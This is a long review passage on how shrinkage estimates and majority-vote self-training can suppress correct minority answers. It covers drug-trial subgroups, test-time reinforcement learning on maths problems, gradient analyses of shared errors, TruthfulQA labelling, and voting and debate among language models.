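Drug trials raise the same problem. When a trial shows that a drug works overall, doctors want to know whether it works in women, older patients or people with a mild form of the disease. Because each subgroup has fewer patients than the whole trial, statisticians have proposed shrinking the subgroup results toward the overall result. Nobody knows the true effects in real patients. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, therefore simulated trials and set the effects themselves.

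Each simulated trial had 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. Wolbers and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a scenario in which the drug worked well overall but did nothing in a subgroup that made up 30 percent of the patients. They compared ordinary subgroup estimates with several shrinkage methods and with a "population estimate", which assigns the overall effect to every subgroup.

The table shows the results for the subgroup in which the drug fails and for whichever subgroup looked worst in each run. Coverage is how often a method's 95 percent interval contained the true effect. Bias and typical error are on a logarithmic scale, and a negative bias makes the drug look better than it is.

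| | Failing subgroup: bias | Failing subgroup: typical error | Failing subgroup: coverage | Worst-looking subgroup: typical error | Worst-looking subgroup: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.00 | 0.20 | 95% | 0.40 | 81% |
| Shrinkage, best coverage | −0.09 | 0.22 | 93% | 0.27 | 91% |
| Shrinkage, lowest coverage | −0.24 | 0.31 | 73% | 0.26 | 89% |
| Population estimate | −0.39 | 0.41 | 15% | – | – |

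Every form of shrinkage made the estimate worse for patients in the failing subgroup. A bias of −0.24 makes an ineffective drug appear to reduce the rate of disease progression or death by about 21 percent.

The same simulated trials give the opposite result for whichever subgroup looks worst. A subgroup can look worst because the drug fails in it or because of bad luck. With shrinkage, the drug really did fail in the worst-looking subgroup in 63 to 67 percent of runs, compared with only 51 percent without it. Shrinkage therefore helps someone who searches the results for exceptions, but harms a group whose difference is real and known in advance.

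The method with the lowest coverage used a heavy-tailed prior, which should keep real exceptions from being shrunk toward the average. It helped little here, probably because the evidence was too weak. The failing subgroup's true effect was only about two standard errors from the overall effect, and among 25 subgroups a difference that large sometimes occurs by chance.

Shrinkage lowered the typical error across all subgroups taken together in every scenario. For trials with time-to-event outcomes, such as survival without progression, the reduction was 25 to 43 percent when the drug worked equally well for everyone and 8 to 13 percent when its effects varied most. Wolbers and colleagues recommend reporting shrunken estimates routinely, but their software can leave a subgroup unshrunken when there is a strong reason to expect a different effect, such as a biomarker directly linked to the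 drug's target.

They also reanalysed a real lymphoma trial with 1,202 patients, in which the new treatment reduced the rate of progression or death by 34 percent overall. In the lowest-risk subgroup, which had only 40 such events, the unshrunken estimate was a 17 percent increase, with an interval from a 37 percent reduction to more than a doubling. The shrunken estimates ranged from an 11 percent reduction to a 32 percent reduction. The subgroup's own data were compatible with either harm or benefit, so the apparent benefit in the shrunken estimates came largely from patients in other subgroups.

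### When most estimates improve

Shrinkage has a good record where no group is very different from the others. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) covers 17 experiments in which Facebook tested between 3 and 72 versions of a message, such as one encouraging people to start a charity fundraiser. More than 20 million users took part in total. The researchers treated the measured results as the truth, simulated smaller experiments from them and checked whether shrinkage recovered the original values.

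Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by about 15 percent on average and did not increase it in any experiment. The paper reports that the error fell for 85 percent of the versions in one passage and for about 90 percent in another. The versions that lost accuracy were mostly the extreme ones.

These conditions favoured shrinkage, since the versions differed only in details like wording and images, and Dimmery and colleagues did not expect any of them to be far better than the rest. A success rate of 85 or 90 percent also does not show which cases make up the other 10 or 15 percent. On Facebook, they were unusually good or bad messages. If they are all the small hospitals in a country, the errors affect the same patients every time.

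### What carries over to language models

In these cases, shrinkage did the most harm to groups that had little data and differed from the average. An invented survey shows why both conditions are needed. Suppose 60 percent of a country supports a policy, and a statistician estimates a group's support by giving the national figure as much weight as 50 respondents from that group. The table shows the average estimate for two groups at a small and a large sample size.

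| Group's true support | Estimate from 10 respondents | Estimate from 1,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| 30% | 55.0% | 31.4% |

Only the estimate for the unusual group with 10 respondents is far off. If the statistician shrinks it toward the average support among similar groups, 35 percent, it falls to 34.2 percent. The weight on the group's own data hasn't changed, so the improvement comes entirely from the better target.

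A language model has no explicit formula like this, but the comparison suggests that a minority is most at risk if it wrote little and disagrees with the groups the model treats as similar. A minority that wrote a lot could keep its distinct views in the model's prior, as could a small group whose views resemble those of its neighbours. Naming the group in the prompt may give the model a better target, if the model has learned something about that group.

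The repair is less useful for rare correct beliefs. When the aim is to describe a group's values, the average of similar groups is often a reasonable starting point. A rare correct belief is more like the excellent small hospital. Marshall and Warren's claim about ulcers contradicted the textbooks, and most claims that do so are false. A model that judged their claim by how often similar claims had proved true would have been better calibrated overall, but even more confident that Marshall and Warren were wrong.

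## Experiments on correct answers that start as a minority in mathematics

A competition maths problem has one correct answer, which researchers can look up even when few of a model's solutions reach it. They can train the model on its own majority votes without showing it the answers, then count the problems on which training suppressed a correct answer. Most of these experiments use test-time reinforcement learning, the method from *TTRL* (2025). "Test-time" means that the model trains on the same problems that researchers later use to score it.

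### How a vote becomes a reward

Suppose a model writes 64 solutions to one problem. Thirty end in the same wrong answer, 20 in the right answer and 14 in assorted other wrong answers. A training step then goes as follows:

1. A program extracts the final answers and counts them. The answer with 30 votes wins and becomes the label.
2. Solutions that end in the winning answer get a reward of 1, and all the others get 0.
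3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.47, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.50. The 30 winning solutions now score +1.06 and the other 34 score −0.94.
4. Training changes the weights so that solutions with positive scores become more likely and solutions with negative scores less likely.

The 20 correct solutions get the same penalty as the 14 stray mistakes, so the wrong answer will probably win by a larger margin next time. With these shares, the right answer would still win by luck in about 8 percent of votes among 64 solutions and about 30 percent of votes among 8.

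*ETTRL* (2025) reports that on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the winning answer often has under 10 percent of the votes early in training. A wrong winner does less damage when it has so few votes. *TTRL* tracks "reward accuracy", the share of solutions that get the same reward as the true answer would have given them. In the example, only the 14 stray mistakes do, so reward accuracy is 22 percent. If the wrong winner instead had 6 votes, the right answer had 3, and the other 55 solutions were scattered among different answers, reward accuracy would be 86 percent.

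Agreement among samples is a narrow form of coherence. The 64 solutions are like answers to 64 copies of one question. A consistent set gives every copy the same answer, and the most coherent such set uses the model's most frequent answer. Coherence across different questions can also use links between them, such as the link between Australia's capital and the seat of its parliament. A vote on one question can't use these links, so a minority answer can become the most frequent only by luck or because training on other problems changes the model's shared weights.

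### What happened to each problem

Average accuracy can rise even when a model loses some correct answers, so Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem separately in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three models on four sets of competition problems, the largest being MATH-500, with 500 problems. Each vote used 64 solutions, 32 of which went into the update. Training went through each set 30 or 60 times, with no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

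For each problem, the paper compares the average share of correct solutions at the first three checkpoints with the average at the last five. Across the three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 21.6 percent of problems "degraded" and 0.7 percent were newly "learned". The paper describes the 21.6 percent as a share of the problems the models could solve at first, but the figures for the individual models match it only if it is a share of all problems. Nearly four fifths of the degraded cases came from one model, Llama-3.2-3B.

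| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 53.8% | 13.8% | 0.8% |
| Newly learned | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Average accuracy before training | 43.9% | 77.2% | 52.9% |
| Average accuracy reported after training | 52.1% | 81.0% | 89.1% |

A problem counts as degraded if at least 50 percent of the early solutions were correct and that share then fell by more than 20 points. So the right answer had usually started in the lead, unlike the one with 20 votes in the example. A problem counts as learned only if its share of correct solutions rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent. One that rose from 40 to 95 percent would be "marginal stable". The ratio of 31 degraded problems to each learned one therefore exaggerates the imbalance. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 36 points while only 0.4 percent of problems counted as learned, so nearly all of its improvement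 must have come from problems in other categories or before the later of the first three checkpoints.

The category closest to correct answers that start as a minority is "marginal degraded", which consists mostly of problems that began with 15 to 50 percent correct solutions and fell by more than 15 points. It contains 6.4 percent of the MATH-500 problems for Llama (about 32 problems) and 2.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B (about 10). By subtraction, only about 0.4 percent of problems (about 2) started in the middle range and held steady or improved for each model. These numbers are small, but they suggest that correct answers with a substantial minority of the votes mostly became less common.

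Lin and colleagues call the period before a wrong answer takes over the "extinction window". On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or had never reliably solved, the right answer won about 58 percent of votes early on and almost none in the final third of training. Some of this fall was inevitable because the researchers selected these problems partly by their final results. But problems that degraded rarely recovered. The share of Llama's solutions that were correct fell from 41.1 percent while the winning answer was still changing often to 3.3 percent after it settled. By then, the right answer had nearly disappeared from the samples, as well as no longer being the most common one.

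Lin and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides this damage, since Llama's rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent on MATH-500. But the gain and the damage can't both have been measured at the end of the same run. Only 2.8 percent of problems were still reliably correct at the end, and the degraded ones had lost 63 points on average, which puts final accuracy below 45 percent even on generous assumptions. The 52.1 percent may come from an earlier checkpoint. If so, accuracy rose and then fell, and anyone who kept measuring it would have seen the damage.

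It is also surprising that so many answers lost after starting in the lead, because in the theory of sharpening, training on a single question strengthens whichever answer is ahead. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems erodes performance on easier ones. If so, some right answers were lost through training on other problems rather than through the vote on their own.

### Small rewards for minority answers

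Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, has three parts. One part, aimed at minority answers, gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least 8 votes, as long as the winner has been changing often. The right answer in the example would qualify with its 20 votes, but an answer with 10 percent of the votes would not. A second part shrinks all the rewards on a problem while its winner keeps changing, and the third skips most updates on problems where a once-contested answer has become dominant.

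The table shows accuracy averaged over the four sets of problems.

| | Majority vote | With minority reward | With all three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 44.1% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

The minority reward alone accounts for more than half of the improvement on each model. The combination also reduced the share of MATH-500 problems on which the model did worse, even marginally, from 60.2 to 28.0 percent for Llama and from 15.8 to 5.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Newly learned problems remained rare, rising from 0.2 to 0.8 percent for Llama, so the combination mainly preserved right answers the model already gave often.

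The minority reward also goes to wrong answers that pass the threshold. When Lin and colleagues raised the reward's weight above 0.3, accuracy fell, and they attribute this to the extra reward for popular mistakes.

### When nearly all the votes are wrong

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested how long training without labels keeps working. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding the solutions in which it was most confident. Its default answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only 3 of the 25. On the other 22, training strengthened the initial answer, whether right or wrong.

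Two of the three changes were from wrong to right. In both cases the model's default answer was wrong, but its most confident sampled solution was usually correct. Rewarding confidence can therefore promote an answer that isn't the default, as with the single highly probable derivation in the theory of sharpening.

He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which more than 40 percent of 64 solutions gave the same wrong answer, and trained the model on majority votes. At a few early steps, one or two of the majority votes were correct. After 100 steps none were, and the model converged on its wrong answers. Yet its accuracy improved on two other sets of problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

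So training can eliminate right answers on the problems it uses and still improve the model on others. This fits Wilson et al.'s finding that most of the change in a model's output on a question comes from training on other questions. Some of the improvement may be superficial, since earlier work cited by He et al. attributes the first gains from such training to learning the expected output format.

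Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable over 600 steps, but with 512 or more, the model's answers agreed with one another increasingly often as its accuracy fell. He and colleagues suggest that with few problems, the model memorises isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. MATH-500 is close to the size at which their runs collapsed, which may be one reason Lin and colleagues saw more damage there than on the smaller sets. The smaller sets were also harder, so the model had fewer right answers to lose.

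Anchoring the model with a KL penalty didn't help much either. With a weight of 0.005, the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic. Using more solutions per vote made each vote more reliable, but the model collapsed sooner. With 32 solutions per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, while with 8 or fewer it lasted through the whole data set. He and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to a stronger push toward the winning answer. Smaller votes also give a minority answer more chances to win by luck.

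By their theorem, repeated voting on one problem ends with all the probability on the initial winner, provided the winner never changes. In practice, the winner sometimes changes. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a vote among 1,024 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8 percent of the time before majority-vote training. After training, the model's individual solutions were right 68.1 percent of the time, so the right answer must have overtaken a wrong winner on about five problems. This is the best evidence in these experiments that majority-vote training can promote a correct minority answer, though it comes from a specialist mathematics model and very few problems.

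### Right answers that survive in the samples

A correct answer that is outvoted can still be useful, because a checker can pick it out. Researchers measure how often a model produces a correct answer at all with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k solutions is right. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, tested two models on about 14,000 maths problems and found that pass@64 was much higher than the accuracy of the majority vote. The most common answer was less likely to be right when it had a smaller share of the votes.

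Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, used 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the initial vote was wrong on half of them. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the right answer at least once in 32 solutions on about 80 percent of the problems. The right answer was therefore present but outvoted on about 30 percent of the problems. That share would be lower on problems not selected this way.

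Majority-vote training often raises average accuracy while lowering pass@k. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both for three models in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, with 8 solutions per problem on AMC and 4 on MATH-500.

| | Average accuracy, before → after | At least one right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC | 17.5% → 21.1% | 49.4% → 31.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC | 20.8% → 28.6% | 56.6% → 49.4% |
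| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 22.4% → 40.7% | 63.9% → 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 44.4% → 52.5% | 65.0% → 57.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 46.9% → 67.1% | 72.0% → 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.2% → 78.4% | 76.2% → 81.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 is an exception, since it improved on both measures. Llama on AIME 2024 is at the other extreme. Before training, at least one of its 16 solutions was right on 7 of the 30 problems. After training, it solved two problems every time and never solved the other 28. Its average accuracy hardly changed, from 6.9 to 6.7 percent, so nobody could have told from that figure alone that several right answers had disappeared.

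If training continues for long enough, variety can vanish altogether. Ye and colleagues found that models eventually gave the same final answer to different problems. They largely prevented this by training only on the reasoning before the final answer. With this change, Llama found at least one right solution on 41.0 percent of AMC problems, compared with 31.3 percent after training with ordinary voting and 49.4 percent before training.

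Hwang and Hwang instead tried a bonus for rare answers, equal to 0.6 times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the votes. If 7 of 8 solutions agree, each of the 7 gets a total reward of 1.08 and the other gets 1.25, so training no longer pushes the model toward unanimity. Ordinary majority voting had raised their model's average accuracy from 35.4 to 48.1 percent but cut pass@32 from 81.6 to 56.1 percent. With the bonus, pass@32 was 71.0 percent, but average accuracy was only 36.5 percent.

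They also had a separate model, trained to judge mathematical reasoning, choose the best of 32 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct on 60.3 percent of problems for the untrained model, 52.6 percent after majority-vote training and 56.9 percent with the bonus. For a developer who has a good checker, majority-vote training was therefore worse than no training.

A bonus like this can keep a right answer among the samples, but it doesn't make that answer the most probable. Hwang and Hwang prove that if the reward and the bonus treat all answers alike, training on a single question never changes which answers are more probable than others. That ranking can change only through something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, or through the influence of other questions, which the proof doesn't cover.

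Yu and colleagues give each answer credit according to its share of the votes, rather than crediting only the most common answer. They also penalise every solution when no answer gets at least 3 of 16 votes, and give less weight to problems on which the model's answers varied widely before training. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B averaged 51.0 percent on six maths and science benchmarks. It averaged 38.0 percent before training, 42.2 percent when trained with ordinary majority voting, and 51.4 percent when trained with the correct answers.

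When every answer received equal credit, the score collapsed to 37.6 percent. Most rare answers are wrong, and equal credit rewards them as much as the rare right ones. The score was also sensitive to the parameter that spreads credit across the answers. Halving it from its best value lowered the score to 42.2 percent, and doubling it lowered the score to 37.0 percent. Yu and colleagues don't report what happened to individual outvoted answers, so the high average doesn't show that many of them survived.

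*TRUER* (2026) adds a component to majority-vote training that can reject the most common answer and reward another one. One problem asks for the smallest whole number for which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The right answer is 1, but after majority-vote training alone, all 32 solutions gave 3. With the added component, 24 of 32 were right. This example was selected because the difference was so large, and the paper also reports failures. On another problem, the component rejected the wrong answer 0 all eight times the problem came up but never found a replacement, and the model still got it wrong.

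*JURY-RL* (2026) treats the majority answer only as a proposal and tries to prove it formally. If the proof fails, solutions with other answers can get some of the reward. On two models, pass@k was 9 to 10 points higher than when a language model judged the answers. The accuracy of single solutions improved much less. This approach only works for claims that a computer can check, so it can't be used for questions of value.

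### Other models and other kinds of question

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and how much larger ones would behave is unclear. Ye and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model still collapsed, but later. But when He and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family, the larger ones collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B lost almost nothing in Lin and colleagues' experiment, probably because most of its answers were already right.

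The training was also unusual in that Lin and colleagues' models saw the same problems 30 or 60 times, which gives a wrong vote many chances to reinforce itself. A single pass through a large, varied collection might do less harm to any one answer, although He and colleagues saw models collapse on large collections too. Votes on maths are also easy to count because the answers are short. With essays, someone would first have to decide which ones defend the same view in different words.

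The number of possible answers may matter most for beliefs and values. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares the same medical questions in free form and with four options. Majority-vote training steadily improved accuracy in free form but made it collapse with four options. Free-form mistakes are spread over many answers, so the right answer can win with a modest share of the votes. Even when the right answer loses, most mistakes correctly get no reward. With four options, all the mistakes fall on three wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, and if it wins the vote, every solution gets the wrong reward.

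## Experiments on shared errors and popular misconceptions

Wilson and colleagues argue that wrong majority answers do harm mainly when the errors on many questions push the model in the same direction. They tested this on maths problems, with five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

### How errors combine in a batch

In each training step, every question in the batch contributes a gradient, a small push on the model's weights, and the weights move in the direction of the sum. Wilson and colleagues calculated this sum twice from the same solutions, once with rewards from the majority vote and once with rewards from the true answers. They compared the two sums by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

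Even two updates based on true answers differ if they come from different questions, because most of each push is particular to its question. When the researchers split the questions into halves, the cosine between the two true-answer updates ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. The majority-vote update from one half agreed with the true-answer update from the other half about equally well, at 0.36 to 0.83. To remove the noise that comes from the choice of questions, they calculated

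corrected cosine = X / √(Y · Z),

where X is the agreement between majority-vote and true-answer updates, Y the agreement between two true-answer updates and Z the agreement between two majority-vote updates. If all three are 0.6, the corrected cosine is 1. If X were only 0.3, it would be 0.5. For all five models the estimate came out between 1.00 and 1.01, and the 95 percent interval included 1.

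At the first training step of Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was right on only about 34 percent of the questions. The comparison leaves out questions on which the solutions were all correct or all incorrect, because training on true answers produces no update for them, although training on the majority vote still can. When Wilson and colleagues put these questions back, the corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but the part of the majority-vote update perpendicular to the true-answer update grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the true-answer update.

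Shared errors have a larger effect on training because their pushes on the model add up. Suppose 100 questions have wrong labels. If the resulting pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about 10 times as long as one push (the square root of 100). If they all point the same way, the sum is 100 times as long. The pushes from true answers have a small part in common, perhaps because careful reasoning helps on many problems, so in a large batch their sum becomes larger than the sum from unrelated errors.

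A batch's combined update can help even with a question whose own label is wrong. In the first batch, Qwen3-4B had 76 questions where the majority answer was wrong but at least one solution was right. The combined update still made right solutions more likely on 82 percent of them.

Wilson and colleagues derive a formula for the error that remains. R is the length of the sideways part of the update, relative to the true-answer update:

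R² = ε · (sₑ² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong label. One question's error has typical length sₑ, and its true-answer push has typical length s_g. The average cosine is ρₑ between pairs of errors and ρ_g between pairs of true-answer pushes. As B grows, R approaches ε · (sₑ/s_g) · √(ρₑ/ρ_g), which is zero only if the errors share no direction.

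The table shows R when 30 percent of labels are wrong, the pushes from errors and from true answers are equally long, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to one of its measured values.

| | 16 questions | 256 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Errors as aligned as the true-answer pushes (ρₑ = 0.02) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Errors five times as aligned (ρₑ = 0.10) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

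With 10,000 questions, the update is about 2 degrees away from the correct direction in the first row and 34 degrees away in the last, although both rows have the same share of wrong labels. In Qwen3-4B, the measured alignment between majority-vote errors was below 0.001, about the same as for a reward chosen at random.

### The same error rate with and without a common rule

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the true rewards in two ways. In one version, they flipped a share of the rewards at random. In the other, they flipped a similar share using the same rule for every question, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true-answer update for Qwen3-1.7B.

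| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips shorten the update without changing its direction. At 30 percent, its expected length is 40 percent of the original. The 1.04 is a noisy estimate, since a true cosine can't exceed 1. The length rule at 30 percent turned the update slightly away from the truth. The formula for R doesn't cover this, because it describes only errors at right angles to the true-answer update, and errors with a common cause can also point in the opposite direction.

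Shared errors aren't always this harmful. An off-the-shelf reward model, which has the same tastes on every question, still scored 0.98.

A popular misconception may affect only one question, in which case it is not a shared error in this sense. If everyone believed that Sydney was Australia's capital but got the other capitals right, the rest of the batch might cancel the mistake's push. The danger is greater when one habit, such as repeating whatever people usually say, produces wrong answers to many questions. Wilson and colleagues expect true answers to have their largest advantage over self-generated labels in domains with widely shared misconceptions. This remains a prediction because they measured gradients only on maths problems.

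### When the same questions come back

The gradient study seems to conflict with Lin, Kuai and colleagues' finding that majority-vote training can eliminate correct answers. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on MATH-500 problems, nearly all of which were absent from its training data. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Only about 4 percent of the majority answers that had been correct were no longer correct after training.

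Repetition can explain much of the difference. The training run in the gradient study was too short to cover its 29,000 problems even once, whereas Lin and colleagues went through each of their small sets 30 or 60 times. If a wrong label comes back 60 times with the same wrong winner, it gives roughly the same push each time, and the total is up to 60 times one push. For 60 unrelated errors, the total is only about 8 times one push. Repetition can therefore make an error peculiar to one question add up as if it were shared by many questions. Wilson and colleagues name such repetition as a second case in which they expect self-generated labels to fail.

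The two studies also scored different problems. Lin and colleagues tested the model on the problems it had trained on, where a repeated wrong label does the most harm. He, Zuo and colleagues saw both results in one experiment, where training on 32 problems with popular wrong answers eliminated the right answers to those problems but improved accuracy on others.

Repetition doesn't explain everything. Most of the right answers that disappeared in Lin and colleagues' experiment had started out ahead of the wrong ones. He, Zuo and colleagues also saw models collapse on large sets of problems but not on small ones.

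In the gradient study, errors from different training steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true-answer updates. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. After 20 steps, a vote among 64 solutions was right on 77.2 percent of MATH-500 problems with majority-vote training and 84.5 percent with true answers, up from 74.7 percent before training. Two updates can thus point in almost the same direction at every step and still lead to different models. Doubling the batch in a shorter comparison didn't close the gap, so the sideways error in single steps can't be the whole cause.

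### ICM on common misconceptions

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built the TruthfulQA benchmark to measure how often language models repeat human falsehoods. Each question comes with several true and false answers. For example, "San Francisco and Los Angeles" is one proposed answer to a question about which cities get less rainfall than Boston. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 2,560 of these question-and-answer pairs as true or false, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the labels and tested it on 1,000 other pairs.

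| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Base model without examples | about 60% |
| Fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4o | 81.9% |
| Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the correct labels | 92.0% |

This is the best evidence that a search for coherence can favour the truth over a popular error. The search could also have avoided contradictions by marking every misconception true and every correction false. It mostly didn't, so truth must have been easier than popularity for the model to predict from one question to the next. The starting point mattered little, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues began the search with eight wrong labels, using the smaller 8B model.

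Wen and colleagues didn't measure how often the corpus contained each answer, so the result doesn't show that the true answers were rare in the training text. Benchmarks include misconceptions that people have already identified, and many of the web pages that mention these misconceptions do so to correct them. In the early 1980s, by contrast, hardly any text corrected the belief that stress causes ulcers. TruthfulQA therefore tests errors that the corpus both repeats and corrects, and provides little evidence about errors that it repeats without correction.

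The benchmark was public years before Llama 3.1, so its questions and answers may also have been in the training text. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this, but they point out that they had changed the format of the questions and that the base model scored not far above guessing. Both facts make memorisation less likely but don't rule it out.

Wen and colleagues also corrupted the correct labels at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as examples in a prompt. ICM's labels worked better, and Wen and colleagues suspect this is because those labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors are probably mistakes that the model was inclined to make anyway. Such mistakes lower average accuracy only slightly, but self-training can't correct them.

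In a second test, Wen and colleagues used a preference that the model had no reason to guess. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. If a minority's standard differs from the usual one and nobody describes it, coherence gives the search no way to find it.

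### When something else is easier to predict than truth

Misconceptions are one case of a wider problem, in which another property of the statements stands out more to the model than their truth. Canavan and colleagues, whose methods labelled political leaning when the prompt asked about facts, also tested this on school maths. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers randomly chose one to give a distracting feature. When the prompt said that a character agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

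This pattern is consistent with the worry that self-training favors majority views, because somebody's agreement was the most damaging of the three distractions even though it carried no information. But the test involved one invented character, not a widespread belief. Canavan and colleagues also used a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute and may fail in different cases, although earlier work found the two about equally accurate on ordinary data.

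In another test, on rare cases, they asked Llama models to tell malicious command sequences from safe ones. The unlabelled examples they supplied were 99 or 100 percent safe. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. Every method that used the unlabelled examples scored 0.75 or less. A method that learned instead from a few easy questions with known answers reached 0.87 with the 70B model, but only 0.67 with the 8B model. With the larger model, a little outside information about truth was more useful than a large collection of mostly similar cases.

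Canavan and colleagues warn that developers wouldn't notice such failures, because without correct labels they can't see that the method has labelled the wrong property.

### Whether other models notice the error

If one model's samples share a mistake, a different model might not make it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives some support for this in maths. It compares ways of choosing among 12 solutions by one strong model. Choosing by agreement across different models beat a vote among the model's own solutions on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points.

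Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. More accurate models may therefore be less useful for checking one another.

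The arithmetic resembles that of the gradient study. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N voters who are right, when each is right with probability p and the average correlation between them is ρ:

variance = p(1 − p) / N · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.2, 15 voters are only as reliable as about four independent ones, and no number of voters is better than five.

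Some of the overlap between models' answers does not come from what they know. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet the choices of some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35.

### What happens to a correct minority in a debate

Voting doesn't account for the reasons behind an answer, so a correct minority might do better in a debate, where copies of a model read each other's arguments and may change their answers. In theory, such debate is a form of coherence sampling.

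The test closest to self-training, in *SLMJury* (2026), had three copies of the small model Qwen3-4B debate whether answers were correct. The copies differed only in how randomly they chose their words. When they disagreed at first, debate led the correct copy to change its verdict in 35 to 40 percent of cases. Overall accuracy fell from 87.8 percent for one copy to 87.0 percent after debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) similarly reports that, in another set of debates, more models changed their answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

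Debate did much better on logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of three or four models work out which characters in a puzzle always lie, which always tell the truth and which may do either. The teams discussed one character at a time. The share of puzzles they solved completely rose from 17 to 69 percent with four characters and from 3 to 36 percent with eight. Part of the gain may come from the extra reasoning, since each model had to reconsider every character in turn.

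Wrong majorities were still hard to correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer in 34.4 percent of the cases where it began in a wrong majority, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent, and one of the weaker models in only 3.6 percent. Models that began in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. Correct minorities often held their position. Rounds in which a wrong majority gave way were rare, but they had the strongest association with a team's final accuracy.

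A correct minority may do unusually well on the puzzles because anyone can check an argument against the characters' statements. In a dispute about what causes ulcers, the debaters may not know the relevant facts, so a familiar argument could easily sound better than a true one.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the minority was right after two rounds of debate. Three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, and 686 debates ended in a 2–1 split. The dissenter was right in 175 of these, or 25.5 percent. Majority voting was right on 74.3 percent of all questions and would have been right on 84.3 percent if every correct dissenter had won. But siding with every dissenter would have lowered accuracy, because the dissenter was usually wrong.

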